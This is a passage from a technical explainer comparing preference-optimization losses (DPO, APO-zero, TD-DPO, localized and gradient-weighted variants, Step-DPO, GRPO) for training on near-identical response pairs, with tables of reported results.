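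After DPO, Llama-3-8B-Instruct's refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 74.4% to 33.4%, and Gemma-2B-IT's fell from 80.5% to 54.8%. Refusal rates on new prompts fell by similar amounts. Both models were trained only to refuse, so the drop wasn't a trade-off between safety and helpfulness.

Adding a supervised loss, which directly trains the model to give the preferred response a higher probability, prevented the drop. Keeping only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES raised refusal rates further. Keeping up to 15% also worked, but keeping more lowered the refusal rate again. The filter mostly removed pairs with two refusals or two harmful answers.

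Two refusals may both be acceptable, so they aren't a minimal pair, and a developer loses little by discarding them. But a CHES filter could also discard the paracetamol pair, which might be the only one in the data that shows the correct dose. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) suggests keeping similar pairs as evidence about which changes improve the policy, without putting them directly into a DPO-style loss.

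### When minimal revisions help

By contrast, D'Oosterlinck, Xu and colleagues (2024) argue in *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* that the two responses in a pair should differ as little as possible. If two answers differ in ten ways, the model can't learn from the pair which difference made one better. In their method, CLAIR, Llama-3-8B-Instruct answers a question and GPT-4 Turbo improves the answer while changing as little as possible. The revision becomes the preferred response.

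They compared CLAIR with ordinary pairs, in which GPT-4 Turbo or an existing judgment picks the better of two separate answers. They also compared DPO with a loss of their own, APO-zero:

−σ(r⁺) + σ(r⁻),

where r⁺ and r⁻ are the implicit rewards of the two answers. The table shows the change in points on MixEval-Hard, a test with known answers, at the best checkpoint and on average over 18 passes through the data:

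| Pairs | Tokens in common | DPO, best / average | APO-zero, best / average |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLAIR revisions | 43% | +0.55 / −1.68 | +7.65 / +2.93 |
| Two answers from the trained model | 39% | +4.00 / +0.56 | +4.65 / +0.02 |
| Answers from other models | 18% | +1.10 / −0.74 | +0.80 / −1.99 |

CLAIR gave the best result, but only with APO-zero. With DPO, it did worse than pairs of separate answers from the same model. On a second set of questions, the two datasets scored about the same under DPO, and CLAIR with APO-zero was again the best combination. The quality of GPT-4 Turbo's writing doesn't explain the gain, because pairing the model's answer with a new answer from GPT-4 Turbo lowered the DPO score by 5 points, even at the best checkpoint.

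At the start of training, APO-zero and DPO push the model in the same direction. But each part of APO-zero has less effect as its answer's probability moves away from its starting value, so a rejected answer that has already lost a lot of probability has less and less influence. A third loss, APO-down, is designed to lower the probability of both answers, and to lower the rejected one more. On CLAIR pairs, it reduced the average score by 5.22 points. This is good evidence that lowering the preferred answer's probability harms the model when that answer is better than what the model normally writes.

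The two studies therefore conflict less than their advice suggests. Razin and colleagues warn against similar pairs under DPO, while D'Oosterlinck and colleagues got their best results from revised pairs under a different loss. "Minimal" also has a looser meaning in CLAIR, where the average revision changes 1,108 characters and may improve several things at once. Neither study trained on pairs as close as the paracetamol answers, which differ in one character and share about 95% of their distinct words.

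### Giving the differing words more weight

Other researchers keep the close pairs and change how much each token counts. In *TD-DPO*, Lai, Lai and colleagues (2026) worked on a model that holds therapy conversations with autistic children. When a child gives a wrong answer, the model should not praise the answer or play along. The team used GPT-4.1 to turn bad replies into good ones, or the reverse, with minimal edits. An expert then checked the results, leaving 912 training pairs.

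Their loss multiplies the log-probability of each token in the rejected reply by a weight, 2 if the token differs from the preferred reply and 0.5 if both replies share it. These are the results for a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters:

| Training | Replies that avoid the fault | Repeated phrases | Average length in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised only | 58.2% | 0.98% | 9.5 |
| Then DPO | 86.8% | 4.13% | 17.8 |
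| Then TD-DPO | 92.3% | 0.33% | 7.8 |

Plain DPO taught the model much of the intended distinction but damaged the rest of the text. It changed the probabilities of shared words more than TD-DPO did, and made the model less likely to stop where a reply should end. Minimal editing improved results with all five losses the team compared. Without the instruction to change as little as possible, plain DPO's result fell from 86.8% to 84.1%, and TD-DPO's from 92.3% to 87.9%. The test has only 182 items, so TD-DPO's lead over DPO amounts to ten replies.

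Reducing the weight of shared words in the rejected reply also makes the shared opening more likely, much as a supervised loss would. In plain DPO, the words before the first difference cancel exactly. If they count only half as much in the rejected reply, part of their contribution to the preferred reply remains in the loss.

*Teaching an Old LLM Secure Coding* (2025) applies the idea to about 10,000 pairs of insecure and repaired programs written by GPT-4o. Its loss compares only the tokens that differ and adds a supervised loss on the rest of the secure program. The researchers measured how often security scanners found a flaw in code by StarCoder2, and how often the model solved ordinary programming tasks at the first attempt:

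| Training | Code with a detected flaw | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| None | 56.3% | 33.2% |
| Supervised only | 31.6% | 38.2% |
| DPO | 31.8% | 38.4% |
| Localized loss | 11.4% | 38.9% |
| Localized loss without the supervised part | 8.0% | 27.4% |

DPO added nothing to supervised training here. The reason may be that its loss covers hundreds of tokens, which dilutes the effect of the few important ones. The last row looks safest partly because, without the supervised part, the model began to write incoherent code in which the scanners found nothing wrong. The localized loss also cut flaws to 16.6% on the same test when its training data contained none of the test's categories of flaw.

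Ignoring shared tokens altogether is risky. Lai and colleagues got worse results as the weight on shared tokens approached zero. *PVminerLLM2* (2026), which extracts coded information from patients' messages, does give zero weight to formatting tokens, but it has a separate mechanism to stabilise the preferred output.

When two answers differ throughout, a word-by-word comparison can't find the important tokens. *GAW-PO* (Dutulescu, Ruseti and colleagues, 2026) compares gradients instead. It gives a rejected token a smaller weight if lowering that token's probability would also harm the preferred answer, or preferred answers in general. With about 209,000 general pairs as training data, GAW-PO averaged 42.0 over 11 benchmarks, compared with 41.0 for DPO. The gap was much larger with a very small β, which lets the policy move far from the reference model. At β = 0.002, DPO lost almost all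 its ability, while GAW-PO scored 47.8, its best result. Calculating the weights took about 63 GPU-hours, compared with 40 for a training run.

Step-DPO (2024) avoids shared text after the difference by cutting the answers short. As *Full-Step-DPO* (2025) describes it, the method keeps the correct steps of a mathematical solution as context and compares only the first wrong step with a correct one. For paracetamol, the context would end at "no more than", and training would compare "4,000 mg" with "8,000 mg". This requires locating the error first, and Razin and colleagues' single-token results show that even such a short comparison can shift probability to the wrong tokens. *Full-Step-DPO* uses a separate model to score every step, so it doesn't need to pick out one error.

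### Displacement with a separate reward

Training a policy with a separate reward reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), for example, compares each response's reward with its group's average. *On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization* (2025) found that the probability of correct responses can rise very little or even fall, because training also lowers the probability of incorrect ones. For agents that use search tools, *On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search* (2025) traces the effect to incorrect responses that resemble correct ones, or to incorrect responses that the policy already assigns a low probability, which training then pushes down more strongly.

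Paracetamol answers that differ only in the dose would meet the first condition. The reward gap wouldn't reveal a fall in the probability of the correct answer, so a developer would have to track that probability during training and, when it falls, check which doses the policy writes instead.
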